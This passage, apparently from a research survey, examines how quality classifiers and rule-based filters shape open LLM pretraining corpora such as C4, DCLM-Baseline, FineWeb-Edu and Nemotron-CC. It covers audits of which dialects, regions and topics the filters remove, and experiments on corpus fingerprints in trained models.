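where *p*<sub>good</sub> and *p*<sub>web</sub> measure how typical its words are of the good examples and of the web in general. DCLM-Baseline keeps the top 10% of documents. "Quality" here means using the vocabulary of helpful answers more than most web pages do. A correct explanation and a wrong one in the same vocabulary would get nearly the same score.

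The choice of text used as examples of good writing made a large difference. On the same 22 benchmarks, Li and colleagues got a score of 41.0 with the mixture of instructions and Reddit answers and 35.7 with Wikipedia. Keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered the mixture's score to 38.7.

The two classifiers select mostly different pages. Su and colleagues ran both on one Common Crawl snapshot and found about 11.4 million pages that at least one rated highly, but only 10.1% of those pages received a high rating from both. Their counts imply that DCLM's classifier also selected about 22% of the pages FineWeb-Edu's selected, and that FineWeb-Edu's selected about 16% of the pages DCLM's did. On a larger sample, DCLM's classifier selected about 11% of all tokens, so the 22% overlap is perhaps twice what chance would produce. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu and one trained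 on DCLM-Baseline may therefore share much less training text than their common source suggests.

### How the recipes descend from one another

Most corpora in the table below combine parts of earlier recipes, with a few changes. The OLMo 2 row follows the account in *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

| Corpus or mixture | Taken from earlier work | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (2023) | MassiveText's rules | scoring of web addresses, line-by-line cleaning, stricter deduplication |
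| FineWeb (2024) | much of RefinedWeb's setup, most of C4's rules | three new rules, deduplication within each snapshot |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | FineWeb's text | classifier trained on Llama's ratings |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | RefinedWeb's rules | faster extraction, fastText classifier |
| OLMo 2's pretraining mix (2024) | DCLM-Baseline, five parts of Dolma, an existing code corpus | new proportions |
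| Nemotron-CC (2024) | DCLM's classifier, the 460,000 pages rated for FineWeb-Edu | ratings by two other models, rewritten text |
| FineWeb2 (2025) | FineWeb's processing | settings that adapt to each language |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | DCLM's rules and good examples | sorting by topic, repetition of high scorers |

Builders sometimes reuse another corpus's filtering rules without adopting the reasoning behind them. RefinedWeb's team had avoided quality classifiers on principle, but for DCLM, Li and colleagues reused the team's rules and added a classifier that discards nine out of ten documents. To train Dolma 3's classifier, Ettinger and colleagues added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, to DCLM's examples of good text.

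Su and colleagues at NVIDIA used FineWeb-Edu's method but trained new classifiers, because the licence on Llama's ratings was a problem. They had Mixtral 8x22B and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-340B rate the same 460,000 pages, then trained a classifier on each set of ratings. They added DCLM's classifier and gave every page the highest of its three scores. This classed 25% of tokens as high quality, compared with between 8% and 14% for any single classifier they tried. They also found that the usual fixed rules removed 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, so they stopped applying those rules to pages with high scores.

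In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) adapted the educational ratings to mathematical pages and computer code, using Llama models as raters to produce FineMath and Stack-Edu. Ai2 used both datasets in Olmo 3. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu and FineMath. Its developers selected Common Crawl snapshots up to 2025, but what counts as educational text still depends on Llama's ratings from 2024.

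A few assistant models from 2023 and 2024 have therefore shaped the standard of good text used to filter many later corpora. This shared influence is narrower than that of the web itself, and it would be easier to change because a builder could replace the ratings without collecting new pages.

Adapting a recipe can't add text that the crawl lacks. *FineWeb2* could test its choices in only 14 languages, and it reports that many of the smaller collections consist almost entirely of text from the Bible or Wikipedia. Any two models that learn the language of one of these collections from web data will probably have trained on much the same text, whichever filters their developers used.

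### Text that a model has rewritten

A language model wrote 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC. Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo 12B, a fairly small model, to rewrite pages from both ends of the quality ranking. The model rewrote low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. It did the same with high-scoring pages, and also turned them into questions and answers, short summaries, extracted facts and organised lists. From about 450 billion tokens of high-scoring text, it produced 1.5 trillion tokens of new text. The team left pages in the middle unchanged because they lacked the time and computing power to rewrite them.

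Replacing low-scoring pages with rewritten versions raised the average score over ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0. But the score on MMLU, the academic exam, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. The team suggests that drops like this may reflect misinformation introduced by the rewriting, but they didn't check whether the new versions were accurate or faithful to the originals.

Rewriting adds a source of similarity that filtering doesn't, because it replaces many writers' styles with one model's instead of leaving their words mostly intact. If the model introduces an error when rewriting a page, every developer who uses the dataset also gets the error, possibly in several formats. The listed training data for both Marin 8B and Apertus 1.5 includes a version of Nemotron-CC, but this doesn't establish how much of the rewritten text either model was trained on.

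### Choosing a recipe by benchmark

Builders rarely choose between recipes by reading the results. They train small models on the candidate corpora and keep the recipe whose models score best. If *M<sub>f</sub>* is the model trained on the output of recipe *f*, and *B<sub>k</sub>* is its score on the *k*-th of *K* tests, they are looking for

$$f^{*} = \arg\max_{f} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} B_k(M_f)$$

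If removing a certain kind of page changes none of the scores, the procedure gives no reason to keep those pages. Because the training budget is fixed, it favors dropping them if replacing them with other text would raise a score.

The FineWeb team compared filtering recipes by training models with 1.71 billion parameters and testing them on eight benchmarks. Once their corpus had caught up with RefinedWeb overall, they noticed that C4 still did better on some tests, particularly HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. They added C4's rules to close the gap. They then tested 16 more rules, whose average scores ranged only from 42.0 to 42.9, and chose three. They trained two models on each version of the data to reduce the effect of chance, but they still relied on small differences on a few tests to choose which kinds of page to leave out of a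 15-trillion-token corpus.

Benchmarks also influenced the choice between whole corpora. Ben Allal and colleagues trained identical models on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on school-like exams (37.5 against 35.5 on MMLU), and the DCLM model did better on everyday reasoning (62.3 against 60.1 on HellaSwag). A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better corpus on each test (37.0 and 62.2), and SmolLM2's developers adopted it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes experiments with both corpora's classifiers for the later part of OLMo 2's pretraining, including a version that keeps only the documents DCLM's classifier ranks in the top 7%.

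Ettinger and colleagues automated the choice for Dolma 3. They divided the web into 24 topics and trained many 30-million-parameter models on different proportions of them. They then fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the proportions, and used it to find the best mix while limiting how much text could be repeated. Dolma 3's tilt towards science and software comes from this step. When the team repeated the exercise with tests that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, each mix tilted towards the skill being tested. This is the clearest evidence that the tests determine what goes into a corpus.

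The method has a reasonable defence. Li and colleagues found that small models ranked ten datasets in nearly the same order as larger ones did, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98, so the results weren't just quirks of small models. When they removed passages from DCLM-Baseline that matched MMLU questions, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked exam questions don't explain DCLM's advantage. A corpus that helps on dozens of tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning probably makes a more capable model.

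The selection still isn't neutral. *OLMoE* (2024) attributes the gains from DCLM-Baseline to its builders' targeting MMLU and similar tests in their experiments. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that academic benchmarks may be a less reliable guide than tests closer to how people use language models. Tests made up largely of exam questions can't detect the loss of a dialect, a local news site or a type of humour. Teams that optimise for the same few tests will tend to favour similar text even if they don't copy each other's filters.

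### Three pages and three recipes

Three invented pages show how the recipes differ. An aquarium's website explains tides in twenty complete sentences under three headings. A 120-word forum post about a harbour, in Scots-inflected English, has eight lines and no full stops ("the watter wis that low ye could walk oot tae the boats"). A clinic's page on breastfeeding has thirty plain sentences and includes an anatomical term from C4's blocklist. In this example, the aquarium's and clinic's pages pass the language check, none of the three pages' addresses is on a blocklist, and no other pages contain the same text.

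| Page | C4 | DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tides | Kept without its headings (follows from the rules) | May be kept (depends on the score) | Probably kept (depends on the score) |
| Forum post | Dropped, since no line ends in punctuation (follows from the rules) | Probably dropped (depends on the score) | Dropped, since too few lines end in punctuation (follows from the rules) |
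| Breastfeeding | Dropped for one word (follows from the rules) | Uncertain (depends on the score) | Uncertain (depends on the score) |

The explanation of tides is close to the description in Llama's prompt, so it has a good chance of reaching FineWeb-Edu. Whether it would reach DCLM is harder to predict. Simple explanations resemble the Reddit answers, but the page has to score higher than 90% of the documents that passed the rules, and most pages in FineWeb-Edu don't score that high.

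C4 and FineWeb-Edu would exclude the forum post even if it were in standard English, because it has no final punctuation. If its author added full stops, C4's language threshold could still exclude it for its spelling, and FineWeb-Edu would probably reject it for its subject, since a remark about boats has little to do with a school curriculum. In DCLM the spelling could count against it directly, because words like "watter" and "oot" are rare among the classifier's good examples.

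The clinic's page avoids the blocklist in the two newer corpora, but it may still be excluded. Llama might have given similar pages a 3 for explaining something clearly, or a lower score for being unsuitable for young pupils. The written rules aren't enough to determine whether the page would be kept, but anyone can check by running it through both classifiers, which Hugging Face and the DCLM team have released.

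## What the filters leave out

Several teams have tested filters on real pages, either by counting what a finished corpus contains or by running a filter over writing of known origin and recording whose pages it rejects. Neither approach is very informative without some idea of what the crawl lacked before filtering.

### Countries and languages

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues checked where 175,000 pages from C4 were hosted and found that 51.3% were on servers in the United States. For every thousand pages on American servers, India had 34 and Nigeria 0.3, though tens of millions of people in each country speak English. A server's location is weak evidence of who wrote a page, since a newspaper in Lagos can rent a server in Virginia. But even if Nigeria's true figure were a hundred times higher, it would be only 3% of the American total.

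English also makes up a large part of the crawl itself. According to *FineWeb2*, about 40% of Common Crawl documents pass FineWeb's test for English, leaving 60% for all other languages combined.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2. Using clues in the web address, such as a .de ending or a /jp/ folder, they labeled about a quarter of them. They counted 1.33 billion English documents from British sites and 546 Chichewa documents from Malawi. Britain probably comes first only because most American sites use .com addresses, which don't identify a country. The labels are also rough, and even those the team was most confident about matched the country declared in the page's code only 41% of the time.

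Many of the smaller collections in FineWeb2 depend on very few websites. The team analysed 5,954 combinations of language and country, and in 34% of them a single site supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 of them one site supplied every document, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation. Two developers who use FineWeb2 for such a language will have trained on the same site and any mistakes it contains.

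The project also showed that auditing a sample can give a misleading picture of the full corpus. In an earlier version, the team used FineWeb's ready-made sample of 350 billion tokens for English and found almost no text for the Caribbean on any cultural topic. The gap disappeared when they used the full corpus, where all 266 combinations of region and topic had at least 50 documents. But 50 is a low threshold, and the topic labels agreed with human annotators only 22% of the time. Developers who train on the 350-billion-token sample still get very little of the Caribbean text.

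Subject matter varies between languages as well. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compared Romanian pages in FineWeb2 with English pages in FineWeb. The Romanian text had much less about science, mathematics and technology, and more about business and food. Different classifiers labelled the topics in each language, so the exact differences are uncertain.

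### The banned-word list

C4's blocklist is the easiest filter to audit, because C4 exists in versions with and without it. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, about 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest. A rule that rejects a page for a single listed word is more likely to remove long pages, because they have more chances to contain one.

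Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among documents that mentioned the identity terms the team checked, those with words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the team judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

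"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" estimates which variety of English each document used, with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places they came from. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that the model classed as African American English, 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned, and 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned. After filtering, the model classed 97.8% of the documents in C4 as White-aligned and 0.07% as African American English.

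### School newspapers and Wikipedia style

Outsiders can read a blocklist to see what it excludes, but they have to infer what a quality classifier excludes by looking at its scores. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 gave high scores to text that resembled books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a copy from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 high school newspapers in the United States. The articles share a genre, their authors are of similar age, and public statistics are available for each school and its neighbourhood.

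The filter gives each article a probability of being high quality. For 968 of the schools, the team estimated how the newspaper's average score depended on the area, with the other factors held constant:

- It was 0.069 higher in an entirely urban county than in an entirely rural one.
- It rose by 0.059 as the share of adults with a degree went from 0% to 100%.
- It rose by 0.010 with each doubling of home values.
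- It rose by 0.006 with each doubling of the number of pupils.

By these estimates, a school newspaper from an urban area where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 0.11 higher than one from a rural area where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. That is a real disadvantage for the rural newspaper, but the model explains only 14% of the variation between schools.

An article's subject affected its score more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored about 0.35 higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 0.25 higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 0.05. Accuracy seemed to make no difference, since the filter scored 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets about the same as 7,700 from unreliable ones.

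FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from ratings of educational value instead, but it also responds to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas they examined. Scores from the two classifiers that NVIDIA trained for Nemotron-CC increased more. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted.

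Some of that increase may be justified, because a tidier page can be easier to learn from. But the ratings used to train these classifiers also seem too high. Human raters who followed FineWeb-Edu's instructions scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference on typical pages may be smaller.

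### Ten filters on ten million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined whether filters reject the same people's pages. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted from that page each site's topic and, where possible, its country and its owner's occupation. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Five were models that compare text with a source such as Wikipedia, one was the set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher, and four were programs that detect English. For most of the filters, they looked at which sites scored in the top and bottom tenth. If topic made no difference, 10% of the sites on any topic would fall in each.

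| Topic of the site | Treated well by | Treated badly by |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | fastText language detector (22% in the top tenth) | classifier modelled on pages that Wikipedia cites (21% in the bottom tenth) |
| University research | classifier modelled on Wikipedia (26% in the top tenth) | CLD2 language detector (8% in the bottom 5.2%) |
| Insurance and care | Gopher's rules (20% removed, against about 27% overall) | classifier modelled on Wikipedia (16% in the bottom tenth) |

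Even two filters based on the same text can score topics differently. One of the five models was a classifier trained to tell Wikipedia from ordinary web pages, and another measured how predictable a page was to a model of Wikipedia's text. Their average scores for the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38. The average correlation among the four language detectors was much higher, at 0.87.

Occupation mattered partly because it determines what people write about. A classifier modelled on pages linked from Reddit put 43% of game developers' pages in its top tenth and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher on all five models. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. Nearly every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite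 because organisations can pay for editing. Company pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive.

The filters also shared a bias against pages from Asia. CLD2, a language detector, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about equipment and product quality, a topic most filters score low. But the language detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the team controlled for topic. Some of the pages mixed English with another language, and others were full of local names that the detectors didn't recognise as English. A developer who swaps one of these detectors for another will probably lose many of the same pages.

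All ten filters predate FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and the team tested each of them separately, whereas builders apply several in a row.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

The most thorough audit of a single variety of English is of African American Language (AAL), and it covers the newer corpora as well. Many but not all Black Americans speak AAL, as do some other people. It has its own grammar, which allows "he at home" without a verb and "he be driving" for something he does regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for AAL in twelve open corpora with the same statistical model that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4. They searched eight corpora completely and sampled the four largest.

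| Corpus | Share of documents labelled AAL | Main quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% | rules |
| Dolma | 0.12% | rules |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% | rules |
| The Pile | 0.08% | classifier, for its web pages |
| C4 | 0.07% | rules and blocklist |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% | rules |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% | fastText classifier |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | educational classifier |

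Some of the other figures are less certain. RedPajama's share of 0.007% is hard to explain, because RedPajama includes a copy of C4 but has less than a quarter as many AAL documents as the team found in C4. For two of the sampled corpora, RedPajama version 2 and the OLMo 2 mix, the shares calculated from the published counts are higher than the published percentages.

C4's blocklist removed more than a third of the documents in African American Language (AAL), but even without the blocklist, AAL would make up only about a tenth of a percent of the corpus. Most of the shortage therefore comes from the web pages in the crawl or from C4's other rules.

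The AAL label is unreliable. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts to which the statistical model gave a 50–60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability of at least 90%. Many of the texts wrongly labeled AAL were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The model must also miss some real AAL, so the true shares could be lower or higher than those in the table.

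Much of the AAL in C4 may not be authentic either. The annotators thought 51% of the texts in which they recognised AAL were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written to them, and the others included posts from corporate social media accounts imitating AAL to sell things. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 shared a sequence of eight tokens with known hip hop lyrics. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since eight tokens are only a few words, but the lyrics collection was incomplete, so other matches may have been missed.

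The annotators judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another on this no more often than chance would predict, so the figure deserves little weight. They agreed much more on whether a native speaker had written a text.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on about 235,000 documents from RedPajama version 2 that the model had confidently labelled AAL, and on the same number in White Mainstream English, the variety usual in American schools and news. The filters included DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers, a language detector, a toxicity detector and large models that rate quality. Thirteen of the 16 gave the AAL documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing. This is surprising because Wikipedia's style is so far from everyday speech.

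The team's own annotations weaken this result. The team used only documents with an AAL probability of at least 80%, but in C4 the annotators could recognise any AAL in fewer than a third of such documents. If RedPajama is similar, many of the "AAL" documents that the filters marked down were keyword lists, which a filter should reject.

The team's other test avoids this problem because it used AAL from known sources: 11,787 passages of transcribed conversation, 10,000 song lyrics and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, so most of the filters treat natural AAL better than the kinds that are common online. But transcribed conversations are rare on the web, so the filters have few of them to keep.

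### From a shared filter to a shared gap

The table suggests that classifiers affect the share of AAL more than rules do. DCLM-Baseline uses RefinedWeb's rules and adds a classifier, and its share of AAL is about a tenth of RefinedWeb's. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that passes a different classifier, and its share is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. FineWeb-Edu keeps nearly 9% of FineWeb's text, so it can have kept only about three in a thousand of FineWeb's AAL documents. The comparison between RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline is less direct because they draw on different crawls.

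When Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC, they found that these two classifiers choose mostly different pages. But low overlap between two corpora doesn't guarantee that each keeps what the other drops. Both classifiers could reject a recipe for soup or an argument between friends, because neither text closely matches a school curriculum or reads much like a chatbot's explanation.

Developers often mix corpora, which can fill some gaps. If corpus *k* supplies a fraction *α<sub>k</sub>* of the training text, and a share *s<sub>k</sub>* of that corpus is of some particular kind, the share in the whole mixture is

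$$s_{\text{mix}} = \sum_k \alpha_k s_k$$

A kind of text will be scarce in the mixture only if it is scarce in every large component. SmolLM2's web data was 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, and Ben Allal and colleagues describe DCLM as the more conversational of the two. DCLM therefore makes up for the scarcity of conversational explanations in FineWeb-Edu. The mixture hardly helps with African American Language (AAL), which makes up about 0.005% of it if documents in the two corpora have similar lengths. That is one twenty-fifth of AAL's share of RefinedWeb.

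Mixing helps even less when the corpora have passed through the same classifier. *Apertus* (2025) lists both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu among the Swiss model's English sources. Hugging Face made DCLM-Edu by running FineWeb-Edu's classifier on DCLM-Baseline, so each page had to pass both that classifier and DCLM's own. The two datasets contain partly different pages, but both lack anything the educational classifier reliably rejects. Apertus's developers also used a version of FineWeb-Edu with a lower threshold, which should restore some of that material.

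The evidence for shared gaps is therefore strongest where independent filters tend to remove the same kinds of text, as with AAL and English from Asia. It is weaker for news, blogs and software, where changing the filter can reverse the result.

### The case for filtering

Filters do remove a lot of unwanted material. The blocklist that removed pages about medicine and same-sex marriage also removed millions of sexual pages. The AAL speakers judged the texts it removed to be inappropriate or stereotyped more often than the texts it kept.

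Filtered text also produces better models for the same amount of training. The Romanian researchers continued training a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on equal numbers of tokens from filtered and unfiltered FineWeb2 text, and the filtered text consistently gave better results. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on developing an Arabic model, acknowledges that classifiers discard some useful text but calls the net effect "strongly positive". However, two of the three classifiers that the model's developers trained failed to identify a single high-quality document in one test set, despite their high accuracy.

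This is a good argument for removing junk, but it doesn't justify every threshold. Su and colleagues trained models with eight billion parameters on one trillion tokens, 73% of them from the corpus under test. One model used FineWeb-Edu and another used the version with the lower threshold, which *GneissWeb* puts at 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times the size of FineWeb-Edu. Both models averaged 53.2 over ten tests. The FineWeb-Edu model scored slightly higher on MMLU (42.9 against 42.4) and clearly higher on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (48.0 against 44.7), but clearly lower on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations (70.7 against 75.4).

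A model trained on the full Nemotron-CC corpus also scored about the same on MMLU as one trained on DCLM-Baseline, although Nemotron-CC has four times as much distinct text. Builders can apparently keep much more of the web without making a model worse on these tests. None of the ten tests measures how well a model handles AAL or answers questions about a small town, so we can't tell from the scores how useful the discarded text would have been.

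### Missing text and model behaviour

A model may still learn an ability when the relevant text makes up a low percentage of its corpus. Dolma's 0.12% amounts to 3.1 million documents labelled AAL, which may be plenty to learn from, while FineWeb-Edu has fewer than 16,000. Neither count is enough to predict how well a model will follow a conversation in AAL.

More text isn't always better. A corpus with twice as many rap lyrics and company tweets might teach a model to caricature African American Language (AAL) more fluently. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so those users may need a model that understands AAL without writing it. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would also rather keep their writing out of training data.

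The C4 audit is one of the few that examined a model as well as a corpus. Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5, which Google had trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that made it choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. It tended to link "Jewish" with favourable answers and "Arab" with unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The difference was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent from its Al Jazeera articles.

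The model's bias matches the corpus, but *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* acknowledges that this doesn't show the corpus caused it. UnifiedQA was further trained on question-answering data, which could have increased or reduced the bias. Separating the two effects would require training otherwise identical models on different text, for instance with more of the Al Jazeera articles and less of the rest.

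## Training experiments: what a corpus leaves in a model and whether later training removes it

Small differences in how corpora are filtered leave traces in the text that a program can detect. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier on documents from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, then tested it on about 24,600 documents it hadn't seen. It picked the right corpus 74.8% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%. Two machine-learning researchers who studied examples from C4 and FineWeb and then sorted 100 more got 63% right, while the classifier got about 87% right on the same two corpora.

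Corpora with closely related recipes are often harder to tell apart. The classifier distinguishes FineWeb from RefinedWeb with 75.5% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%, but it distinguishes DCLM-Baseline from each of the other corpora with at least 97% accuracy. It distinguishes FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb, the corpus it was filtered from, with 78% accuracy, so selecting pages by educational score is enough to change the text noticeably.

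### What the fingerprints consist of

Mansour and Heckel call these marks fingerprints. To find out what the fingerprints consist of, they altered documents from C4 and FineWeb in several ways, including rewording them with GPT-4o mini, and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the text | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Reworded sentence by sentence, same structure | 83.2% |
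| Reworded more freely | 79.5% |
| Reworded freely, with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Original words, with line breaks and list marks removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Layout accounts for a large part of the fingerprint. Removing line breaks and list marks lowered the classifier's score by 15 points, while rewording every sentence lowered it by only four. DCLM-Baseline is an extreme case, because its text extractor often puts a blank line between sentences. The corpora also differ in vocabulary, since word counts alone were of some use in telling them apart, and in subject matter. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb contain much more advertising than the corpora whose builders also used a model to select pages, and FineWeb-Edu contains a lot of text about science and education.

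High accuracy in this test is therefore weak evidence that two corpora would give models different opinions. A classifier could identify a corpus almost perfectly from its blank lines, even if its pages expressed the same range of views as those in any other corpus.

### How well a model predicts text from another corpus

A more direct test is to train a model on one corpus and measure how well it predicts text from another. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, which is the average loss *L* per token put through an exponential:

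$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 30 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

Mansour and Heckel trained eight small models of the same design on 3.2 billion tokens each. They trained each of the first seven on a different corpus and the eighth on equal parts of all seven corpora. The table gives some of the results, with a column for each model and a row for each kind of test text.

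| Test text | C4 model | FineWeb model | DCLM model | FineWeb-Edu model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 41.4 | 45.1 | 34.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 54.8 | 53.1 | 32.3 | 57.2 | 33.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 31.4 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 26.4 |

Each model did best on its own corpus. On DCLM text, the FineWeb model's loss per token was much higher than the DCLM model's, by ln(53.1/32.3), or 0.50. Some of that gap must come from the blank lines, which the FineWeb model had not been trained to predict. On FineWeb text, the C4 model's loss was only 0.13 higher than the FineWeb model's. The FineWeb-Edu model did worst on all six other corpora, as one might expect from such a narrow selection.

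The mixed model was trained on only a seventh as much of each corpus as that corpus's specialist, yet it came second on every corpus. Most developers of fully open models now mix several corpora, so any single corpus probably influences their models less than these experiments suggest. Two developers who mix the same few corpora may also end up with more similar models than two who each choose one. The models tested were very small and had little training, though, and a larger model might adapt to an unfamiliar layout after a few lines.

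### Fingerprints in the text that models write

Mansour and Heckel also tested whether the text a model generates reveals which corpus it was trained on. They used three base models, each trained on a single corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. Each model generated 8,192 texts, starting from a single token. A classifier trained on the original corpora identified the correct corpus for 89.15% of these texts, compared with 89.76% of real documents from the same corpora.

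The three models also differ in size, developer and length of training, but this matters less because the classifier was not trained on any model's output. A quirk of Falcon's design could help the classifier only if it happened to make Falcon's text resemble RefinedWeb. When the team trained a classifier on generated text instead, accuracy rose to 95.59%, so the models do add distinctive features of their own. Generated text is also an imperfect imitation of the corpus, because another set of classifiers could tell it from real documents about 90% of the time.

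The method can also roughly recover a training mixture. The makers of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of the first RedPajama, published two models along with the proportions of books, code, encyclopedia articles and web text used to train each. Mansour and Heckel classified 2,048 texts generated by each model and got close to the true proportions for most sources. Researchers could try the same test on a model with an undisclosed corpus to find out whether its developer used FineWeb or DCLM-Baseline. But the test needs a base model that will continue from a single token, and the leading assistants aren't available in that form. It also misclassified some ordinary Common Crawl text as C4, and identifying a developer's corpus would require telling such similar web datasets apart.

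### What models learn from any English corpus

Other measurements show hardly any effect of the corpus. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested 1,418 versions of models saved during pretraining. Some of the models were trained on The Pile and others on OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The models came in three designs and ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

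The team took tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences and compared the probability that each model gave to a word with three simple predictors:

- how common the word is
- how often it follows the preceding four words
- how close its meaning is to the words before it

Every model's predictions first tracked how common each word was, then followed increasingly long sequences of preceding words. At the peak, the three predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities, and after the earliest steps they always explained at least half. The result hardly changed when the team counted words in the corpus that the model had not trained on, so The Pile and OpenWebText are nearly interchangeable on this measure.

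This is compatible with the fingerprints. The models agree about most words because predicting English takes mostly the same knowledge whichever corpus a model learns from. A classifier can identify the corpus from the few words on which they differ, especially in a long document where weak clues add up. A difference in values would also barely affect averages like these, because few words in a typical sentence depend on anyone's values.

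### One training setup and 25 corpora

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models with the same setup, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes up to one billion parameters, and three random seeds. The seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. The corpora include C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and variants such as Dolma without Reddit and DCLM-Baseline refiltered with FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

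Training runs that differed only in their random seed still produced models with different accuracy. At the largest model size, the standard deviation between runs was up to two percentage points on most tests for some corpora. A gap of a point or two between models trained on different corpora may therefore be due to chance.

Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can show which corpus will be best for a larger one. The scores of a single set of models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two corpora about 80% of the time. The study reports scores and rankings on ten multiple-choice tests, and these reveal little about whether two models get the same questions right. If two models each score 60%, they could both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions.

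To measure the corpus's effect on likeness, one would compare two averages:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{different}}$$

Here *A*<sub>same</sub> is the agreement between models trained on the same corpus with different seeds, and *A*<sub>different</sub> is the agreement between models trained on different corpora. If Δ is close to zero, models from developers who pick different corpora from the list are about as similar as models from developers who pick the same one.

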